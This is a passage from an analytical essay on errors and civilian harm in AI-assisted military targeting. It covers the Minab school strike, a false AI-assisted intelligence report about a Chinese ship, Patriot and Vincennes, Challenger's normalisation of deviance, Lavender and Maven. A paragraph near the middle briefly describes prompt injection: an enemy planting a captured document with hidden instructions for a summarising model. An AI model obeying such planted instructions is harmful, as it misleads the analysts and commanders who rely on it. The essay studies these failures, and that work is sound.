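The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether anyone had counted how many entries for Iran were out of date. Analysts could have estimated the number before the war by comparing a few hundred randomly chosen entries with recent images.

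Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm who had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that if AI simply copies what the military already does, "it can speed up that type of error". In his view, the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

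The Pentagon had not published its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026. It had opened an independent investigation in March, and investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

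Outside investigators have reached harsher conclusions than the officials who spoke in March. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and its investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Amnesty International concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. Both findings concern the attackers' conduct, and neither depends on whether the mistake began with a person or a computer. Shalev reports that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times without a reply, so they had to work without the American records.

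#### Changes after the strike

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts also hope to connect the separate databases and have a program compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, flagging any conflict for a person to examine.

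Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab, since Iranian business listings included it. But a new clinic or a shelter for displaced families may not appear in any public source. Reviewers might then take the lack of a warning as evidence that a site is military, just as Skitka's students assumed nothing was wrong when their aid failed to report a problem. Central Command could measure this risk by planting records of known schools and hospitals among the targets, then counting how many the software flags and how many of the rest reviewers find.

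### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that the US military had produced using AI circulated across the military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces began to prepare a response. This account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources.

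This was a near miss because the error was discovered before it led to an attack on the ship. The error could have been far more serious than an ordinary targeting mistake, since an American operation against a Chinese ship could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

It remains unclear what the AI contributed. A language model might have invented the cargo, mistranslated a document or confused two ships. It might also have accurately summarised a false report from a human source, which would make the case similar to Minab. Each possibility would need a different remedy. For example, comparing a summary with its source documents would expose an invented cargo but not a source who had lied.

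It is also unclear how the error was discovered. A routine check may have worked as intended, or one sceptical person may have happened to ask the right question. People may also have examined the report more closely because its content was so extraordinary. If so, we can learn little from this case about how well the military checks more ordinary reports, such as one that gives the wrong street for an ammunition depot.

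Nor does one catch reveal the catch rate, which also depends on how many false reports nobody noticed that spring.

### How the four cases differ

| Case | Where the error was | What people did | What was known beforehand | Could it have happened without AI or automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | In the crew's reading of accurate data, after a misleading transponder reply | Passed on a false report of a descent and fired | Apparently little about how crews read displays under stress | Yes, AI played no part |
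| Patriot, 2003 | In the software's classification of aircraft | Did not stop the launches | Mode IV had failed in exercises | Unlikely in this form |
| Minab, 2026 | In an outdated database entry | Approved the school as a target | Auditors had criticised the database | Yes, but speed may have made it more likely |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | In an AI-assisted intelligence report | Began to respond, then found the error | Unclear | Unclear |

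Patriot is the only clear case in which software made the original mistake and people followed it. Minab also involved a commission error if Maven recommended the school, but the mistake was in the data Maven received. A more accurate model would have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have helped at Minab only if it could also detect that the record was wrong.

The Minab strike could have happened without AI, since the United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it had such software. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens, according to The New York Times.

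Speed still matters, because the faster an army strikes, the more old errors it acts on before anyone has time to find them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Without Maven, planners might have left the school for a later day, when somebody could have noticed the sports field, or they might have struck it anyway.

The Vincennes case shows how the response to a ship's failure to fire on an attacker can contribute to another ship firing on a civilian aircraft. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, which had not fired on the approaching aircraft. The Navy then stressed to its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe cites these revised rules as part of the background to the Vincennes captain's decision to fire a year later. The rules may have been sensible, but they made it more important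 to know how often a crew would mistake an airliner for a fighter.

The remedies proposed after the later accidents could also reduce the kind of error that prompted them but increase another kind. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted people to have more control, while Central Command responded to Minab partly by giving AI more of the checking. An army would have to count wrongful attacks and missed threats before and after each change to know whether the change had helped.

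### What case reports can and cannot establish

A detailed inquiry can show how an error gets past several people. The Vincennes investigation found that an experienced officer did not glance at his own console before repeating a report that could lead to an attack. Someone might reasonably have expected him to check, but one such case is enough to show that this safeguard can fail. Inquiries can also reveal whether anyone knew about a fault beforehand, as the Defense Science Board did with Mode IV.

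Inquiries cannot show how often such failures happen. For example, two headquarters might each make 10,000 decisions. The first receives 100 wrong recommendations and catches 99 of them, and the second receives one and misses it. Each has one accident and one inquiry. Both inquiries may find that a reviewer trusted the software, even though the first headquarters has poor software and excellent reviewers, and the second has excellent software and reviewers who may catch nothing.

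Investigating the site of an accident does not produce an error rate either. Amnesty International found that US forces had hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. Investigators examined this compound because the attack had hit a school, so the ratio of one in 13 cannot be applied to American targets in general. Dividing the one known school by the 1,000 targets of the first day gives 0.1 per cent, which is at most a rough minimum for the error rate, since a mistaken strike on an empty building would probably never have led to an inquiry.

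Hindsight also makes errors look easier to catch than they were. Once someone knows that the building in Minab was a school, the entrances and the sports field seem like obvious signs. To judge the reviewers fairly, investigators would need to know how many other sites showed similar changes, how often reviewers noticed them, and how often the changes were ordinary alterations to a real military base. These figures would have to come from routine records, because nobody opens an inquiry when an analyst catches the error and removes a school from the target list.

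Even the account of a single accident depends on what the equipment recorded. After the Vincennes fired, the ship's situation report stated that the aircraft had been descending, and three other crew members supported the sailor who had reported the descent. The tapes showed they were all wrong. Without the tapes, investigators would have relied mostly on the crew's testimony and might well have concluded that the airliner had dived towards the ship.

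## How organisations come to treat untested reliance as normal

The US armed forces knew from exercises that Patriot did not reliably identify friendly aircraft, and auditors had criticised the target database years before the strike on Minab. Sociologists have studied why organisations carry on after such warnings. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Diane Vaughan explains such behaviour as the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong.

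### The seals on Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. The design specifications did not allow gas to damage the rings at all. When engineers first found erosion, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived the requirement and kept flying.

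That first decision set a precedent, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Engineers treated further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They judged each new case against the damage that earlier flights had survived, so the limit on acceptable damage expanded like "an elastic waistband". NASA had ranked the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It later reclassified the joint as having a backup, and in the month before the Challenger accident it closed the problem in its reporting system.

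A space shuttle flight in January 1985 came close to disaster. The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, and engineers later found that gas had burned past the first O-ring and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. The weather was cold again a year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, and the engineers still had no test data.

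In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because a flight with erosion was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual. Eventually erosion became so common that people saw it as routine. NASA did ground the shuttle for problems that clearly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct, so general recklessness is a poor explanation.

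Engineers did not hide the erosion. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about it, but that senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was, which she calls structural secrecy. NASA's safety office could not run independent tests, and the agency cut its safety staff as it flew more often. People who had followed every rule were convinced that they had done all they could.

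NASA's leaders also took confidence from 24 launches without a loss. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a loss rate of about 12 per cent. Several of those flights had also damaged the seals, which made the record even less reassuring.

The pattern returned after an inquiry and many reforms. Foam from the fuel tank repeatedly struck the shuttle, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers twice postponed the deadline for fixing the problem, the second time until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight foam damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

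### Practical drift over northern Iraq

NASA formally approved each departure from its standards. People can also abandon a written procedure little by little without anyone approving the change. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire*, his book about two American helicopters that American fighters shot down in 1994.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional auditors. An American radar plane was controlling both flights. The weather was clear, and nearly all the equipment worked.

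The orders required fighters to search the zone before other allied aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the Black Hawks, which often flew to a town just inside the border, but had not told the F-15 pilots. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe a second departure from procedure in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. On the radar plane, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. Crews had stopped passing helicopters from the first controller to the second, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed a waste of time.

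That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the border, and the second did not know they were there. Experienced instructors were on board to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and nap. The shortcut had looked safe while the helicopters kept to their usual route.

The commander of the operation drew the wrong conclusions from what he saw himself. He often flew in the helicopters and believed the radar plane was following them. He also attended briefings for F-16 pilots, whose papers listed the Black Hawk flights, and assumed that every squadron received the same list. But the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the list, and the F-15 pilots didn't have one. An army that judged its use of AI by visiting its most careful headquarters could make the same mistake.

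Drift explains only part of this accident. Leveson and colleagues note that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so the crews were partly filling a gap. The fighter pilots also failed to report the unknown aircraft to a commander on the radar plane, although their superiors had repeated that rule about a week earlier. Officials told GAO that discipline among F-15 pilots was poor and that a growing rivalry with F-16 pilots may have made them rush. Drift explains how the controllers lost track of the helicopters better than it explains why the pilots fired so quickly.

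### From trial use to dependence

A headquarters could come to accept untested reliance on AI advice in five steps. It tries a system, and the results look good. Because nothing has visibly gone wrong, nobody audits the recommendations. An older check then seems redundant, so someone removes it. The staff use the time they save to handle more recommendations. Eventually they can no longer do the work without the system.

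The first step was sensible and is well documented. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the exercises began in 2020 around a table in a headquarters basement and now take place three times a year. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps built the system, reports that soldiers progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days, and when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it.

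Evidence for the second step is incomplete. Testers and evaluators examined the software during the exercises. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C", which suggests that officers could see its faults. But armed forces have published no audit of recommendations in routine use, though classified ones may exist.

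The claim that an older check was removed rests mostly on inference. The corps has shown that a much smaller team can produce the same output, but no public evidence shows that a commander dropped a check because Maven had done well. Staff cuts may have weakened the review of civilian harm before Minab, though no source attributes those cuts to confidence in AI.

According to CSIS, US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as had been possible before Maven.

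There is also some evidence of dependence. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over limits on how the military could use its models, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used the company's model, Claude, in their opening operations against Iran (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another, according to CSIS. This shows that the Pentagon depended on a supplier, but not that analysts have lost the ability to build a target list themselves.

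The evidence supports some of the steps, but does not yet show that each one led to the next. Challenger also differs in an important way, because NASA's engineers examined the seals and recorded the damage, whereas a headquarters that does not check the recommendations it receives has no record of anomalies.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay on language models by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, who describes something closer to this second situation. Rehberger is especially concerned about attackers who hide instructions in text that a model will read. He says companies relax or skip human oversight because most of the time nothing bad happens and "it worked last time". In his view, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". An intelligence service whose model summarises captured documents could make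 the same error, since an enemy might plant a document containing hidden instructions. The quoted passage gives no figure for how many companies have reduced oversight, so it is better evidence of how the process could work than of how common it is.

Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a similar argument about the Pentagon's chatbots, warning that temporary permissions become standard practice, but it gives no example of a military unit where this has happened. The Army does take the general danger seriously. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025), an article from its safety centre, applies Vaughan's idea to soldiers who skip steps or postpone maintenance. It quotes a warning that newcomers who learn on the job may never find out that a shortcut breaks a rule. Similarly, an analyst who joins a headquarters after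 its staff have stopped opening a second image for each target would have no reason to think a check was missing.

### What the missing staff used to do

A team of about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If any of the other 1,980 or so had been checking the work, doing without them could reduce safety by lowering the share of errors caught, even if output stayed the same.

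Most of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell may have been doing clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. They moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. If Cukor's estimate applied to the 2003 cell, its staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people could do at most a third as much, even if they spent all their time on analysis, though software now does some of that work too. This is only a rough guide, because Cukor was speaking loosely about the period in general.

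Automating clerical work can prevent errors. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to mistakes, and a program that transfers coordinates will not swap two digits as a tired person might. But someone who copies a target from one system to another also has to look at it, and may notice that the two systems disagree or that a supposed barracks has a playground. Nobody would have listed this check as one of her duties or counted how often it happened, so planners could remove it without knowing it existed.

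Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. If a team of 20 divided that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds from each of two people if every decision had a second reviewer. The Army has not said that one such team would handle all 1,000, but the calculation shows how little time that pace leaves for the chance discoveries of a larger staff. Researchers could estimate the value of those discoveries by giving a large team and a small one the same exercise, with the same hidden errors, and comparing how many each finds.

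### Why speed wins

Pfaff (2026) writes in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, that the speed of a decision is easy to measure but its quality is not. An analyst can, at least in principle, check whether software was right to identify a vehicle as a tank. But when software proposes a plan, the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available.

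General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, assessed its developers by how efficient targeting became, according to Probasco. This gave them freedom to change the software when something did not work. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour also counts targets that people dismiss, so it does not necessarily reward approvals. But an officer who spends ten minutes discovering that a building is a clinic adds only as much to the total as a colleague who approves a target at a glance.

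Fear of falling behind adds to the pressure. The Pentagon's AI strategy describes a race in which "speed wins", according to Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point. It directs the department to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that use AI too little may have their funding reviewed. Slowness may be the greater risk, since an army that decides too slowly can lose soldiers and wars, but judging this requires an estimate of both risks.

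The harm from a mistake also falls largely on other people. Sullivan contrasts the armed forces with companies, which can lose customers or lawsuits when their AI fails, whereas taxpayers pay for a failed weapons project and civilians suffer from a wrongful strike. NASA is an even more troubling comparison, because it let its standards slip twice even though its accidents publicly killed its own astronauts. An army gets much less warning when its mistakes kill strangers in places that investigators cannot reach.

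Secrecy makes outside correction harder. Sullivan points out that a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but classification keeps independent researchers from the data they would need to check a targeting system. Declassifying records or admitting more inspectors might not be enough. NASA's reviewers had access to the agency's records and still relied on the project's own analysis. An inspector with a top-secret clearance who received only the supplier's test results would be in much the same position.

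Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody feels responsible. Michael Hay, an Army psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say that he used the best tool available. Hay cites an experiment in which flight crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding than crews with paper ones. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strong automation bias will be in Army units under the stress of combat.

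The Black Hawk case shows how responsibility can go unclaimed even without AI. The radar plane's surveillance crew said that the controllers were responsible for tracking aircraft in the zone, while the controllers said that unknown aircraft were the surveillance crew's job, according to Leveson and colleagues. The military investigated 14 officers, and the only one who was court-martialled was acquitted, GAO reports. A commander who uses a targeting system is responsible for each strike she approves, but that does not make anyone responsible for the system's error rate over a thousand recommendations. The developer can blame the operators, the operators can blame the intelligence, and the commander can say that lawyers reviewed the target.

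### Faults that arise before soldiers use the software

Some problems that soldiers come to accept in a system begin years before they receive it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the program, and the people who will use it have little say until the final tests. By then, major changes are expensive. Ding, a political scientist, examined three accidents and one success using official documents, online archives and interviews.

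An engineer on Aegis, the combat system of the USS Vincennes, had wanted the display to show how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument, and sailors had to work out from successive readings whether an aircraft was climbing. Before the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radar missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training. The Patriot case may be the closest military parallel to Challenger's seals, because people had found the specific danger and put the system into service anyway.

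Poor design can also cause practical drift. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had touch screens that crews regularly disabled to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The captain had grown used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards, and the crew became confused about which station was steering.

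Ding contrasts these cases with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers had worked with users from the start. When the rush of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from its users.

The comparison is useful, but Ding acknowledges that the Kabul example covers only one mission. Waterfall development was also typical of military software, so it probably produced many programs that never contributed to an accident. To estimate how much the method raises the risk, someone would have to compare accident rates for software developed with and without it.

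Maven's development resembles the approach Ding recommends, with frequent revisions and soldiers working beside engineers. This should help with confusing displays and other faults that users can see, but it helps less with convincing false labels, because nobody will report them.

### Drift without disaster

Hindsight can make drift look reckless. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later said this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because the people deciding on each launch did not think they were gambling with lives.

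Most organisations take shortcuts, but researchers rarely study those that do so for decades without a disaster, so nobody knows how often drift ends in one. Leveson and colleagues report that an Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes that contributed to the Black Hawk shootdown. A similar search on an ordinary day might find nearly as many, but nobody spends two years investigating a day without an accident.

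A few sources avoid part of this problem. In 1988 congressional auditors reported that the Navy's tests of Aegis had been unrealistic. Their report appeared three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but Ding notes that they had finished their interviews months earlier, so the accident could not have influenced what they heard. The auditors also examined the testing of five other systems. Following up all six systems would give better evidence of whether weak testing predicts accidents than studying Aegis alone.

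Some organisations seem to become safer through routine. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have excellent safety records even though their equipment is complicated and dangerous. They attribute this to experienced operators, a willingness to learn from failure, and rules that let junior staff make decisions when they know more than their superiors. If they are right, repetition does not inevitably make people careless, and a headquarters that used AI every day might become better at catching the AI's errors.

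However, Ding points out that much of this evidence comes from operations outside combat, where commanders kept other goals from compromising safety. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was coordinating air defence for a carrier, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compares this incident with the Black Hawk case. A carrier group that is very good at launching and landing aircraft can still misidentify one of them.

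Researchers also disagree about how departures from procedure affect safety. In studies of high-reliability organisations, letting experienced operators bypass a rule often makes operations safer. On the McCain, however, bypassing the normal mode removed protections. An army therefore has to find out what happens when people break rules, because counting the violations will not show how safe it is. This is easier on a flight deck than after an air strike, because the crew can see whether the aircraft took off safely.

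Even good feedback may not be enough. NASA's engineers saw the damaged seals and discussed them in formal reviews, but they kept adjusting their idea of acceptable damage to fit what they found. An army that audits its targeting software could do the same. If it expected 1 per cent of recommendations to be wrong and found 3 per cent, it might decide that 3 per cent was normal, especially if no known disaster had followed. The acceptable error rate would be harder to raise unnoticed if commanders had set it in writing before the first audit and agreed what they would stop doing if the software exceeded it.

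## What data from deployed systems show about errors and civilian harm

The Israeli army reportedly audited Lavender, one of its targeting systems, before relying on it heavily in Gaza. Lavender scores almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people with high scores become potential targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, although the army knew that roughly 10 per cent of the marks were errors.

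### What Lavender's 10 per cent measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. A sample of that size is large enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If it contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly marked, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent.

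What counted as an error is less clear. A police officer or civil defence worker might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing. One source said the data used to train Lavender had labelled such people "Hamas operatives". If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. They also had to rely on intelligence files, which may have contained the same phone records the software had used.

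The 10 per cent also applied only to the score threshold in use when the staff drew their sample. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 10 per cent of them are wrongly marked. If lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are wrongly marked, the overall error rate doubles to 20 per cent. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but nobody outside the army can say whether that is close to the real number of errors.

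The sources said that for alleged junior militants, the only human check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. By design, this check could not catch any man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The same officer said the staff had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so when they saw that the system was usually right. His account is more direct evidence than anything published about Maven that good results can lead an army to drop an older check.

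### How far the account can be trusted

The Israeli military rejects this description. It told +972 Magazine that such software is an auxiliary tool, that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that no such kill list exists. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes more generally that outsiders cannot fully check reported claims without access to the army's systems.

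The sources also disagree about timing. One said the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale within about two weeks of the start of the war, but the sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists reportedly came after about two weeks. If both accounts are right, the approval came as that bombing was ending.

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, described more varied practice. Reviews took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. One person thought this was acceptable in a war, but said "they sometimes cut all the work". Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

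This supports part of the earlier account, although the Post's sources were also mostly unnamed and may have included some of the same people. Twenty seconds was probably not the normal review time throughout the war, but five hours cannot have been normal in the early weeks. Reviewing 37,000 people at five hours each would take 185,000 hours, or about fifteen 40-hour weeks for each of the roughly 300 soldiers who staffed the target centre.

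### How many deaths commanders allowed

Improving Lavender's accuracy might have prevented only a small share of civilian deaths, because a strike that killed the intended target and his neighbours counted as correct. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, whereas the army had previously allowed none for targets of that rank.

In a hypothetical example, an army makes 100 strikes on people marked by software. Each strike kills the marked person and five civilian bystanders, and ten of the marked people are civilians, so the strikes kill 510 civilians in total. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 civilians. With the same error rate, choosing only strikes that kill one bystander would save 400, if the army could still find 100 such strikes. When commanders accept many deaths per strike, their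 limit on bystander deaths can affect the civilian toll much more than the software's error rate does.

The Post reported that the army had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and that some people thought automation had enabled this by producing so many low-level targets. It did not try to separate the two causes. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, also thinks policy and technology are hard to separate. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), she attributes the gap between American and Israeli standards to policy as much as to technology.

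Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings by dividing the number of people in a district, estimated from mobile phones, by the number who normally lived there. The system showed a green light if occupancy was 25 per cent or less. If it detected 2,000 people in a district of 10,000, it would show green at 20 per cent, but the true figure would be 40 per cent if half of those present were children without phones or had flat batteries. A building could also be full even when the district's average was low. The soldier thought telephoning residents would have been slower but more accurate.

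### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Snow, dense foliage and decoys can hinder it, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. Earlier models did worse, with accuracy sometimes below 10 per cent in new terrain, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of later reporting.

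These figures are out of date because developers have since revised the models many times. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war with Iran, and no newer accuracy figure appears to be public.

Even when they were current, the figures did not provide the error rate needed to calculate exposure. "60 per cent correct" might mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed 40 (omission errors), but the number of lorries it wrongly called tanks would still be unknown. It might also mean that 60 of every 100 labels were right. The figures also do not measure how well an analyst performs when working with Maven. If the analyst and the model missed tanks independently, at least one of them would find about 94 per cent of the tanks, but both probably do worse on the same images.

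A correct label can also contribute to a wrongful attack. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success because the object was a vehicle, but if Barakat is right, the mistake was about who was inside.

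### A strike that nobody could trace

In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped find targets. The military later acknowledged that the strikes had unintentionally killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because a missing record is not evidence that AI played no part.

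Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not investigated the technology behind the choice of target, so this omission may be common. Reviewers usually try to establish whether civilians died, which they can do without asking how the target was chosen.

Israeli commanders apparently had a similar problem before the strike. The Post reported that intelligence reports for senior leaders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's, and one former official doubted that the staff who wrote the reports always knew which were which. A commander relying on these reports could not have checked AI recommendations more carefully than others.

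The American agency responsible for Maven's imagery analysis has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If the label stayed attached to a target until after the strike, investigators of future cases like al-Rawi's could tell whether AI-made intelligence was used.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Bot Mutiny reports the counts Shabibi used to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. They come from Airwars' records, which include alleged American strikes as well as those the military has acknowledged.

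| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

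The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily arise by chance. A few unusually deadly attacks can also change the average number of deaths.

The quality of the records may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the later period combines work by two organisations. The same page gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 that are either confirmed or reported by at least two credible sources. The study's minimum for just four years is 104, which is above 91, so it probably includes deaths that Airwars classes as weakly supported or contested, unless Airwars has regraded some cases.

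In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, in the version published by The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also acknowledges other causes for the rise in deaths and says that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes its role almost impossible to establish.

### The other change of 2017

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let commanders at lower levels approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software.

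Strike counts under later presidents make this explanation more convincing. Common Dreams quotes counts of 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 during Joe Biden's four years. Strikes fell to about 13 a year under Biden, even though Maven was more advanced and more widely available by then. If Maven had been the main cause, they should have stayed frequent. After Trump returned, they rose to 124 in 2025, according to a count by the research organisation New America in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*.

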